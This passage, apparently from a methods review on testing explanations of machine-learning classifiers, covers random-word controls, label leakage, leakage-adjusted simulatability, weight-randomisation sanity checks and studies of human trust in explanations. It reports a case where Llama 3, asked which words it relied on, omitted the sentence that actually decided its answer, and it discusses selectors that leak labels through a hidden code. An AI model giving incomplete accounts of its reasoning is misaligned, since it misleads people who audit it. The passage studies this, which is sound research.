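- **Choosing the better model.** People saw a text twice, each time with up to three fragments highlighted that had led one of two networks to its label. Both networks gave the same label, but one was less accurate in general. People had to decide which network was more reasonable.
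- **Guessing the class.** This was the usual guessing test with up to three visible fragments, scored against the network's label.
- **Checking an uncertain prediction.** The network was unsure of its answer. People saw its predicted class, the probabilities, three fragments for that class and three against it, and guessed the true class.

Besides LIME and LRP, the methods included DeepLIFT, which works like LRP but traces the difference between the network's output on the text and its output on a blank input. Grad-CAM-Text uses the network's sensitivity to the phrases it detects. The last method fits decision trees that imitate part of the network and reports the phrases those trees use. Scores again run from −1 to 1.

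| Method | Better model: Amazon | Better model: arXiv | Class: Amazon | Class: arXiv | Uncertain: Amazon | Uncertain: arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME, words | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
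| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees, phrases | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

On Amazon reviews, no method was significantly better than random at helping people choose the better model. An experimenter who ran only this task would have concluded that LIME's words were no better than random ones. But when people guessed the class, LIME scored 0.69 on reviews, compared with 0.06 for random words and 0.12 for random phrases.

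The lack of advantage on the first task may be due more to the task than to the explanations. The workers' agreement was only about 0.05 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If three people who see the same highlights hardly agree on which network is better, their average scores will stay near zero whichever method produced the highlights. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also found that people preferred explanations with more highlighted text and sometimes penalised oddly placed highlights, neither of which has much to do with the quality of the network.

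LIME's lead also disappeared when people checked uncertain predictions, probably for a different reason. People saw the network's predicted class and tended to follow it. On Amazon reviews, they scored 0.53 with random words when the network was right and −0.43 when it was wrong. With LIME, they scored 0.50 and −0.45. Half the predictions were wrong, so the positive and negative scores nearly cancelled out. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME found convincing words both for and against the predicted class, which left people undecided.

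Fragment size affected the scores for guessing the class of abstracts. Random phrases scored 0.29, slightly more than the words selected by LRP and DeepLIFT (0.26 each). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the comparison was also unfair, because three phrases of two to four words showed six to twelve words in total, while the word-level methods showed only three. Both methods scored clearly higher than random words, which scored 0.07.

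Samples from one abstract about electronic circuits show why phrases help. Five random words were "not", "This", "one", "basis" and "MML". Five random phrases included "circuit topologies" and "sampled value even", which give a much better idea of the subject. On Amazon reviews, random phrases scored only 0.06 higher than random words. A few consecutive words often reveal the topic of an abstract, but a random phrase from a review may describe the product without judging it, or mention a minor fault in a product the reviewer liked.

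### Whether the explanation has failed

There is a good case for taking a null result at face value. Researchers extract rationales to help people understand a prediction, and keep them short because they expect that to make them easier to understand. If readers learn no more from a rationale than from randomly chosen words, it has failed at its stated purpose. This is true even if the rationale contains information that only a model can read, because the full text already contained that information and the rationale was meant to make it accessible to people.

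The method might still work at another length, on another task or for other readers. Without a test, this is no reason to favor it, because the same could be true of any method, including one that picks words at random.

The best reply is that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't help people guess the label. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) discusses a model that bases a diagnosis on the name of a hospital. The name wouldn't help anyone guess the diagnosis, so the rationale would probably do no better than random words. But it would show what the model had learned from its training data, and people could see from it that the diagnosis may be unreliable. An auditor could find this more useful than a list of symptoms.

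This reply is right about the purpose, but it holds only if the rationale is faithful and people notice the problem it reveals. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's first task tested something close to the second condition, and on Amazon reviews the explanations helped no more than random highlights. Anyone who defends a rationale this way should test it for the purpose they have in mind, again comparing it with a random selection.

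Measuring the model's own performance isn't enough. *Learn from A Rationalist* recommends judging rationales by how accurately a model predicts the label from a limited share of the text. By that standard, the selector that shows the first or last word would get a perfect score.

### Finding the reason for a null

Some explanations of a null are much cheaper to check than others, and an early answer can make the later checks unnecessary.

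1. **Show other judges the full text.** If they score only slightly higher than judges with random words and both scores are high, the texts are too repetitive for any selection to help much. If both scores are near chance, the task is too hard or the question is unclear.
2. **Test a selection made by people.** Cut human-marked passages to the same number of words and fragments as the rationale. If they beat random words, a useful selection of that size exists and the method missed it. If they don't, the length or the display is a more likely cause.
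3. **Train new classifiers on the extracts.** Train one on the rationales and another on the random selections, and test both on new texts. If the first is much more accurate, the rationales contain information about the label that the judges couldn't use.
4. **Look for a code.** Train a classifier on the positions of the visible words, without the words themselves. If it can predict the label, the selector may be using positions as a signal. A code made of colours would escape this check, so also train a classifier on the unselected words and compare it with one trained on what is left after removing random words.
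5. **Let judges practise.** Show new judges some examples with the correct labels, in both conditions, and then repeat the test with new texts. If those who see rationales improve more, the rationales contain cues that people can learn. These may still be a code, so this check doesn't replace the previous one.
6. **Test faithfulness on the model.** Hide the rationale from the model and measure how much its output changes, then hide equally many random words. A larger change for the rationale is evidence that the model relied on those words, even if people couldn't use them.
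7. **Change the format.** Repeat the human test at other lengths, with phrases or sentences in place of single words, and with the rest of the text visible. Use a new random control that matches each format.
8. **Test the intended use.** If the rationale is supposed to help people find a model's mistakes or choose between models, give them that task, with random selections as the control.

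## Interpreting an advantage, and adding further controls

Beating randomly chosen words is easy, because most words in a text reveal little about its label. Even the program that ignores the classifier and picks words from a sentiment dictionary does so. In the invented film review, it would show "lovely", "drags", "flat" and "bored", which give the word-counting judge the same 34-point lead over random words as the sensible rationale did.

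An advantage over random masking shows that the visible words are informative about the label. To show that they also explain the model, the experimenter has to rule out other ways of finding informative words.

### When the choice of words gives away the label

Label leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the predicted label without showing how the model reached it. A written explanation can leak the label by stating it, and a rationale, which can only quote the text, can leak it through the choice of quotation.

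Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, found an example with Meta's language model Llama 3. They gave it artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked it to name the sentiment about the film and select all the words it had relied on. It selected only "hollow" with the first ending and only "resplendent" with the second. In more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective that was.

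Judges who saw only "hollow" would guess well and easily beat judges who saw a random word, but part of their success would come from a sentence they couldn't see. Suppose that both endings are equally common and that each adjective is equally likely to be good or bad. A review with "hollow" in second place is then negative 75% of the time, because it is always negative with the first ending and negative half the time with the second. But if a selector always picks the adjective that describes the film, every review for which it shows "hollow" is negative, so the selector's choice adds the other 25 percentage points.

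Puli and colleagues call this encoding. Let $v$ be the visible positions, $x_v$ the words in them, and $E_v = 1$ the event that the method selected exactly those positions. The explanation encodes the label $y$ if, for some selections that occur in practice,

$$P(y \mid x_v, E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v).$$

In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.75. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) uses nearly the same definition of label leakage, under which a selector leaks if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of a label.

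Methods that use the predicted label to choose the words can leak that label especially easily. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that such methods can leave out evidence against the predicted class, making that class look more likely than it is. The random-mask control doesn't correct for this, because a random choice of words can't depend on the label, so leakage increases the method's advantage over random masking.

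### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

A model's simulatability is how well an observer can predict its outputs. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score, LAS, that measures how much written explanations improve these predictions while controlling for leakage. The observer predicts each output from the text and explanation together, from the text alone, and from the explanation alone. Let $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ be 1 if the respective prediction for example $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. An explanation counts as leaking if $c_i = 1$. With $n_1$ leaking and $n_0$ other explanations,

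$$\text{LAS}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,c_i = g}(a_i - b_i), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1}{2}.$$

An invented study with 100 explanations shows the effect of the adjustment:

| Explanations | Number | Right with text and explanation | Right with text alone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 78 | 70 | +10 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 9 | 12 | −15 |

Overall, the explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 82% to 87%. The whole gain comes from explanations that give away the answer, which raise accuracy by 10 points, while the others lower it by 15. LAS gives both groups the same weight, so it is (10 − 15) / 2 = −2.5 points.

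Something similar happened with real explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. The observer, a trained language model, predicted 92.3% of answers when given a model's explanations of its own answers, and 90.1% when given explanations written by people. But the LAS scores were −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones. Hase and colleagues stress that leakage alone doesn't make an explanation bad. They estimate that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on these questions and 97% of the time on a task about how two sentences relate.

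LAS can't be applied directly to the guessing test. Judges in that test see only the explanation, so every correct guess would count as a leak. To calculate LAS for a rationale, an experimenter would also need predictions from judges who read the full text, with and without the rationale highlighted.

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, because one group is then empty. On a set of true-or-false questions, it also reports a LAS of 0.131 for sentences that merely restated the question with its answer, and only 0.024 for relevant facts that people had written down. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) had already found that LAS rates such restatements highly, and proposed a score, also called REV, that measures what an explanation adds to a restatement. But in the tests reported in *RORA*, REV gave a bare statement of the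 answer 0.147 and the facts −0.038.

Their own method, RORA, uses a small model to find the words that reveal the label, then trains the observer to ignore them. It scored the facts at 0.115 and the restatements at 0.043. Adding the answer to the facts raised their score only slightly, to 0.119.

The most recent work in this line, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), tests language models as observers. The models saw examples of a classifier's predictions, with and without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's output on new texts. The explanations changed the models' predictions only slightly. One likely reason is that the models could classify the texts themselves.

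An earlier study had tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues therefore added an explanation that gave only the name of the hidden class, for example "surgeon". It beat every other concept-based explanation they tested under these conditions, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including this label-only baseline whenever a study hides the class names.

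### Further controls one by one

As a further control, the experimenter can show readers the first $k$ words of the text, where $k$ is the number of words in the rationale. This is harder to beat than scattered words because readers get ordinary prose. A rationale that beats it is better than an extract anyone could make without software. News items often begin with their main point, but film reviews often end with a verdict, so the last $k$ words are a useful second control for reviews.

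**Keywords chosen without the model.** A ready-made list of sentiment words will do, or the experimenter can build one from labelled texts. One simple score for a word $w$ is

$$s(w) = \left|\log\frac{p_{+}(w)}{p_{-}(w)}\right|,$$

where $p_{+}(w)$ and $p_{-}(w)$ are the shares of positive and negative reviews that contain it. A word in 30% of negative reviews and 6% of positive ones scores $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. The control shows the $k$ highest-scoring words of each text. The labels must be the true ones, because a list built from the classifier's output would contain information about the classifier.

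To beat this control, a rationale has to reflect context, for instance by leaving out "lovely" when that word describes only the songs. If the rationale and the control tie, readers don't need the model to find useful words. The rationale may still be faithful, since a classifier could rely on the same words as the list.

**Another model's rationale.** The experimenter trains a second classifier for the same task and applies the same explanation method to it. If judges predict the first classifier equally well from either rationale, the words in the rationales may reflect the task more than the model. Texts on which the classifiers disagree are the most useful. On these, judges should lean towards the label chosen by the classifier whose rationale they see, although a rationale that leaks the label would also produce this result.

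There is some evidence that explanations can contain information about a particular model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own answers help predict the models' behaviour and reveal information an external observer doesn't have.

**Randomising the network's weights** tests whether an explanation depends on anything the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Maps based on plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, did not change however many layers were randomised.

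Integrated Gradients, the best method in the guessing test by Lu and colleagues, gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores soon bore no relation to the original signs, but the bird's outline remained visible because the method multiplies by the input. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any classifier, produced images that closely resembled some saliency maps. So a map can look convincing even if it contains no information about the model.

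In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. An explanation that stays the same for such a network can't show how the original network connected inputs with their correct labels.

For a guessing test, the experimenter runs the explanation method on a copy of the classifier with random weights and shows judges the words it selects. Many methods will then select words no more useful than random ones. Beating this control mainly shows that the advantage did not come from the method's built-in preferences, such as one for rare words. Comparing the words selected from the trained and randomised networks is cheaper because it needs no judges. At a length level of 10%, two unrelated selections of scattered words share about 10% of their words, so a much larger overlap means that the selection depends partly on something other than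 training.

Neither passing nor failing these checks is conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation, for example, passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. An explanation might therefore change partly because of this noise.

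**Human-marked passages** are an upper reference that a rationale doesn't have to beat. They let researchers calculate how much of the available improvement a method achieved. In the study by Jain and colleagues, FRESH's scattered words closed 22 of the 34 points (about 65%) between scattered random words and human-marked passages on film reviews. Part of that gap may come from the passages being easier to read.

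Human markings are a poor upper reference for models. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested whether classifiers kept their predictions when given only the marked words. RoBERTa, the most accurate model, kept its predictions less well than simpler models on five of six datasets. In one example, annotators marked the evidence for an album's release year but not the album's title, which readers of the whole text would take for granted. Without the title, the model's confidence in its answer fell almost to zero.

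If half the texts are misclassified, as in Hase and Bansal's tests, judges who always name the true label score 50%. But judges can still score above 50% without help from the explanation. In the tests by Poché and colleagues, a language model that saw only the texts and class names scored above 70% on several datasets. Even if it matched all of the classifier's correct predictions, it must also have matched more than 40% of the errors, since $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. This is probably because the same texts are hard for both models. A study with misclassified texts therefore still needs a condition without explanations.

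| Control | What it holds fixed | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask | Number of words and fragments | Any text of this amount and form would do |
| Opening or closing sentences | Number of words | A fixed part of the text would do |
| Keywords chosen without the model | Number of words and their general link to the label | Typical words for the label would do |
| Another model's rationale | Task, explanation method and length | The words fit any model trained for the task |
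| Randomised weights | Explanation method, network design and text | The method's own preferences produced the result |
| Label-only explanation | What judges learn about the label | The whole gain came from revealing the label |
| Human-marked passages | Number of words and fragments | Nothing, as this is an upper reference |
| Texts the model got wrong | Explanation and display | Judges matched the model only by naming the true label |

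### Testing the words left out

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reversed the guessing test in its human study by hiding the rationale and showing people the rest of the text. If a rationale contains all the evidence about the label, people should guess the label no better than chance from the remaining words.

Two evaluators read the paper's short beer passages with each rationale word replaced by an asterisk. The passages were in random order, and the evaluators didn't know which method had selected the words. They first guessed the sentiment, then said whether the remaining text was sufficient to judge it. The guess came first because people who can call a text insufficient straight away may do so to save time. The evaluators agreed about sufficiency on 76% of a sample of 50 texts.

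| Method that chose the hidden words | Guessed the sentiment | Called the text insufficient | Guessed the sentiment when they called the text sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues (2016) | 63.5% | 43.5% | 69.0% |
| New method | 58.0% | 54.0% | 66.3% |

The new method adds the training penalty for leaving useful words behind. Evaluators guessed less accurately than with the old method and called more texts insufficient, and both results suggest that the penalty worked. The published figures also imply that when evaluators called a text insufficient, they guessed correctly about 56% of the time with the old method and 51% with the new one, so their answers about sufficiency were mostly reliable.

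Both methods left evidence behind, since accuracy stayed above 50%. The study had no condition that hid the same number of words at random, so it can't show how much better than random either method was at removing evidence.

This test can pass a selection that conceals relevant text. If someone hides "hollow" in the review that ends with "That is it", the remaining words contain no verdict on the film, so Llama 3's selection would pass even though it concealed the sentence that determined which adjective mattered. Puli and colleagues prove that such selections can get the best possible score when scores are based on the unselected inputs.

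### Random words with a machine reader

The same paper also compared learned selections with random ones using trained classifiers in place of human readers. On longer beer reviews, a classifier trained on random words was right 65.7% of the time with 10% of the text and 72.3% with 20%. With learned selections, accuracy was 82% to 87% at 10% and 84% to 88% at 20%, compared with 87.6% for the full text. The advantage of learned selections over random words was 16 to 21 points at 10% and 12 to 15 points at 20%.

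These leads show only what a trained classifier can use. The method that gave the machine reader its highest accuracy at 10% was prone to codes. Only 68% of the words it selected were in passages that people had marked as relevant, compared with about 86% for the other three learned methods.

Training causes much of the problem, because a reader trained on selections can learn accidental patterns in them. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector to keep 10% of each beer review, without rewarding it for choosing useful words. A classifier trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy, but it didn't generalise well to new reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little evidence about the sentiment.

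A general-purpose language model avoids this training, but experiments by Poché and colleagues suggest that it can classify many texts without help. The experiments used models with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make more use of explanations. That still wouldn't show what people can use. When Hase and colleagues took the observer's role themselves, they predicted people's answers better than the trained observer did, but models' answers worse. The average difference was 12.8 percentage points.

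People and machines also differ when they see only the unselected words. The old and new methods differed by one point for a trained classifier (74.6% and 73.6%) and by 5.5 points for the human evaluators. A study that used only the classifier would have found the methods almost equally good at removing evidence. Machine readers are useful for pilot studies and for finding codes, but a claim about human readers needs human judges.

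### Choosing controls for two purposes

Suppose a film website wants its editors to sort reviews by reading a tenth of each. The test should use a random sample of reviews, including those the model misclassifies, and score answers against the true label. Useful comparisons are a matched random mask, the closing words, a keyword list and human-marked passages. Controls that use randomised weights or another model's rationale are unnecessary, because the editors don't need to know how the classifier works.

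The scores might be 63% for the random mask, 70% for the closing words, 74% for the keyword list, 75% for the rationale and 88% for the human-marked passages. The rationale scores 12 points higher than the random mask but only one point higher than the keyword list. Unless a larger study confirmed a useful lead over the list, the website could use the list and save the cost of running a model.

An auditor who wants to know why the classifier labels reviews as it does needs a different test. Judges should see the whole review, the classifier's label and the highlighted rationale, then predict how the classifier will label an altered version of the review. Since judges already know the first label, the rationale can't help them merely by revealing it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses a similar design, in which a language model predicts another model's answers to changed questions.

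Suppose again that the classifier called the invented review negative because it associates songs with bad reviews. The auditor replaces "songs" with "costumes", and the label changes to positive. Judges who saw "songs" highlighted have a reason to expect this change, while those who saw "drags", "flat" and "bored" would expect the label to stay negative. The faithful rationale is more useful here, although it would have failed the ordinary guessing test.

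The auditor should choose the alterations before looking at any rationale and use the same ones in every condition. The label should change in half of them, so that judges who always predict no change score 50%. The control conditions are no highlights, random words, keywords chosen without the model, and another model's rationale. The auditor can check separately whether the highlights change when the model's weights are randomized.

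Every extra condition needs its own large set of answers, so both experimenters should name one main comparison in advance. The website's main comparison is between the rationale and the keyword list, and the auditor's is between the rationale and the other model's rationale.

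## Adapting the control to highlights, images and written explanations

When judges can read the whole text and the explanation only highlights some of its words, they see the same amount of text in every condition. A random control is still necessary, but it corrects for the effect of receiving any explanation at all. Highlights can make people read more carefully, distract them, or make a machine look competent even if the highlighting is meaningless.

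A test needs three conditions to separate the effect of receiving an explanation from the effect of its content: no explanation, a meaningless explanation and the real one. The first effect is the score with the meaningless explanation minus the score with none. The second is the score with the real explanation minus the score with the meaningless one.

### Random highlights in hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowd workers had made up the deceptive ones. A linear classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, correctly classified about 87% of the 320 test reviews. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance.

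Lai and Tan compared real highlights with random ones, using 80 workers per condition. Each worker judged 20 reviews, and five workers judged each review. In one condition, workers saw the classifier's prediction and the ten words with the largest weights, with darker shading for larger weights. In the control condition, the page looked the same but highlighted the same number of words at random. Lai and Tan measured trust as the percentage of the time workers followed the prediction. It was 78.7% with the real highlights and 73.4% with the random ones (p < 0.001).

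Random highlights also made workers follow the prediction significantly more often than the prediction alone did. The published accuracies imply that this increase was at least seven points. Workers who saw only the prediction were right 61.9% of the time. If they had followed right and wrong predictions equally often, at a rate $f$, then

$$0.87f + 0.13(1 - f) = 0.619,$$

which gives $f$ = 66.1%. They in fact followed wrong predictions less often than right ones, so their overall rate must have been lower than that. Meaningless highlights therefore raised trust by at least 7.3 points, and choosing the right words added 5.3. A study without the control would have credited the classifier's words with the whole increase.

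The 5.3-point difference is less certain than its p-value suggests. The p-value is consistent with a test that treats all 1,600 answers in each condition as independent, although each worker gave 20 of them. If answers by the same worker correlate at 0.05, the p-value rises to about 0.01, and if they correlate at 0.1, to about 0.04. The effect of the random highlights would remain significant in both cases.

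Random highlights can also look implausible. In a hotel review, they will often fall on words like "the" and "of", and people who notice this may discount them. Matching the parts of speech is optional in the guessing test with hidden text, but it matters more here because the control should look like something a machine could plausibly have produced.

Lai and Tan also tested highlights without a prediction, but didn't compare them with a random version. The highlights raised accuracy slightly but significantly above 51.1%. Lai and Tan suspect that the gain came from the three training reviews that workers saw beforehand. One worker noticed that a deceptive training review had many highlighted instances of "my", and looked for the same pattern in the test.

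### Trust and accuracy

Higher trust is an improvement only if the additional predictions that people accept are right. Let $q$ be the machine's accuracy, and let $f_r$ and $f_w$ be the shares of right and wrong predictions that people follow. With two possible labels, trust $T$ and human accuracy $A$ are

$$T = q f_r + (1-q) f_w, \qquad A = q f_r + (1-q)(1 - f_w).$$

If an explanation raises both $f_r$ and $f_w$ by $x$ points, people's accuracy changes by $(2q-1)x$ points. If the machine is right 87% of the time, a ten-point rise in trust raises their accuracy by 7.4 points, even though they have become no better at recognising its mistakes. If the machine is right half the time, their accuracy stays the same, and if it is right less often than that, their accuracy falls.

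The random highlights in the hotel experiment raised accuracy by at least five points, because they led people to rely on a machine that was usually right. The trust level of 73.4% implies an accuracy of at least 67.3%, assuming only that people followed wrong predictions no more often than right ones.

With real highlights, accuracy was 72.5%. Solving the two equations for that condition shows that workers followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. The 74% could be off by about six points because only around 210 answers concerned wrong predictions. With the prediction alone, workers followed at most 66% of the wrong predictions. So the real highlights improved accuracy, but probably also led workers to accept more wrong predictions.

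The difference $f_r - f_w$ measures how well people distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. It was positive in all five conditions with a prediction, but significant only in the one with random highlights and the one that stated the machine's accuracy. In a follow-up, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), people again trusted right predictions more than wrong ones, and the difference was significant, but some participants couldn't understand why the highlighted words counted as signs of deception.

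In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found the same limited ability in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, including those on hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted people's own answer, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. People therefore had some sense of when to listen, but they rejected about two thirds of the corrections that would have helped them.

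People can also trust a machine more after hearing information that should make them trust it less. Lai and Tan told some workers that the machine was only 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing on this task. Those workers followed it significantly more than workers who heard nothing about its accuracy. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of the effect.

An experimenter can separate trust from accuracy by varying how good the model is. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes a design for detecting offensive tweets that combines three classifiers, which are 97%, 76% and 3% accurate, with faithful explanations, unfaithful ones or none. With the 3% classifier, anything that makes people follow the predictions more often makes their answers worse, so an empty but persuasive explanation can't be mistaken for a helpful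 one. A simpler option is to use equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, as Hase and Bansal did.

### Uninformative maps for images

For images, explanations are usually heatmaps laid over the picture. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether these heatmaps help people learn how a classifier behaves. They recruited 1,150 people, and their main analyses cover the 723 who passed the screening, about 30 in each condition.

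In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps during the test prevents label leakage, because participants can't read the answer to a new image off its map. One group received no maps, and a control group received bottom-up saliency maps, which mark the visually striking parts of an image without using the classifier.

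The score compares people who trained with and without explanations:

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ images with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ images without explanations})}.$$

A prediction counts as correct if it matches the classifier's output, whether or not that output is true. The overall score combines the tests after 5, 10 and 15 images. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

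Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that look alike to a layperson. The third confused kit foxes with red foxes, two ImageNet classes.

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up saliency (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
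| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation on huskies and wolves, as were plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on leaves. No method helped on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image matters but not what about it matters. Knowing that a classifier uses the ears doesn't show whether it responds to large ears or pointed ones, and this is a bigger problem when the two classes look similar.

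The fox results also show why a condition with meaningless explanations shouldn't replace one with no explanations. Averaged over the three tests, people were right 60% of the time with plain gradients, 56% with the control maps and 60% with no maps. Without the no-map condition, plain gradients would have appeared to help slightly.

Colin and colleagues' data only weakly support their claim that the uninformative control maps made people worse at predicting the classifier. Compared with no explanation, these maps changed accuracy by −3.0 points on huskies and wolves, +1.6 on leaves and −3.8 on foxes. With about 630 answers per condition, the standard error of each difference is about 2.8 points, before allowing for several answers from the same person.

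A bottom-up saliency map may also be misleading rather than neutral. In a photo of a husky in the snow, the animal is probably more striking than the background, so the map would draw attention away from the snow that the classifier relied on. Using the real heatmap of a different image would avoid this bias. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), a study of guessing people's ages from photos, compared good heatmaps with two lower-quality versions, one of them from a model that often focused on the background as well as the face. Such a comparison can show whether people benefit from better explanations or respond equally to all of them.

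Real explanations can also make people less accurate. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), 150 crowd workers saw an image with its correct label and tried to pick the incorrect label a classifier had given it. Seeing visual explanations lowered their accuracy by roughly 10%. Comparing these explanations with a meaningless overlay would help show whether their content misled people or any overlay would have distracted them.

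### Written explanations that say nothing

Psychologists call an explanation placebic if it has the form of a reason but contains no information. The term goes back to an experiment published in 1978 by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people in line at a library photocopier whether she could go first to copy a few pages. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she said she was in a rush, 94% did. But 93% also agreed when she said she had to make copies, which they already knew.

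Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with a mock-up of a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight. One group received no explanations, another received placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and the third was told how the app calculated calories and nutritional values.

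Two people in the first group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the group with real explanations. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the first group chose it, but four people in each of the other two groups did.

The gap in stated trust between two and nine out of ten is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005, Fisher's exact test), but the gap between zero and four salads could be (p ≈ 0.09). With ten people per group, the study is also too small to establish that placebic and real explanations work equally well.

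The placebic explanations weren't completely empty, either. One included the promise that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result. They may have responded to the promise rather than to simply being given a reason. A cleaner control would either leave the promise out or show it to all three groups.

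Eiband and colleagues recommend placebic explanations as a baseline for future studies. Ooge, Kato and Verbert used the same three conditions in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* to test how explanations affect 37 adolescents' trust in an app that recommends maths exercises.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) measured learning as well as opinions. Crowd workers practised chess puzzles that involved two tactics, forks and pins, and then solved test puzzles without help. During practice, a computer assistant recommended a move after each mistake. The researchers wrote all the explanations, including placebic ones such as "This move is the most advantageous" and actionable ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

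The score for a puzzle was

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{number of moves} \times \text{number of seconds}}},$$

so fast solutions with few mistakes scored highest. Every puzzle took at least two moves. The last column shows how quickly someone would have to solve a puzzle without mistakes to get the average test score.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score | Equivalent time in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
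| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | 41 seconds |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | 48 seconds |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 | 30 seconds |

In the test, actionable explanations were significantly better than placebic ones (p = 0.024) but not significantly better than no explanations. During practice, the placebic group had scored highest, significantly higher than the group without explanations.

These results come from 208 test attempts by 70 people. The researchers excluded another 163 attempts because people didn't finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. Excluding failures can hide an effect if one group fails more often, but the share excluded was almost the same in all three groups (43% to 44%). A bigger concern is that each person contributed about three attempts, so the p-value of 0.024 may be too low.

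One kind of explanation taught people more than the other, but a survey alone would not have shown this. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly for satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.504), satisfaction with the assistant (p = 0.851) or how well the assistant explained its moves (p = 0.213).

However, Shymanski and colleagues go too far in concluding that people are equally satisfied with any coherent explanation, because their evidence is non-significant differences between groups of about 30 people. They had also expected placebic explanations to be more satisfying than none, but found no evidence of that. They suspect the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever one appeared.

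*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) tested the prediction that people would do better, and be more satisfied, with highlights chosen by humans or by saliency methods than in the control condition. Instead, the control conditions did as well as the best highlights and the best written explanations.

### Random controls for free text

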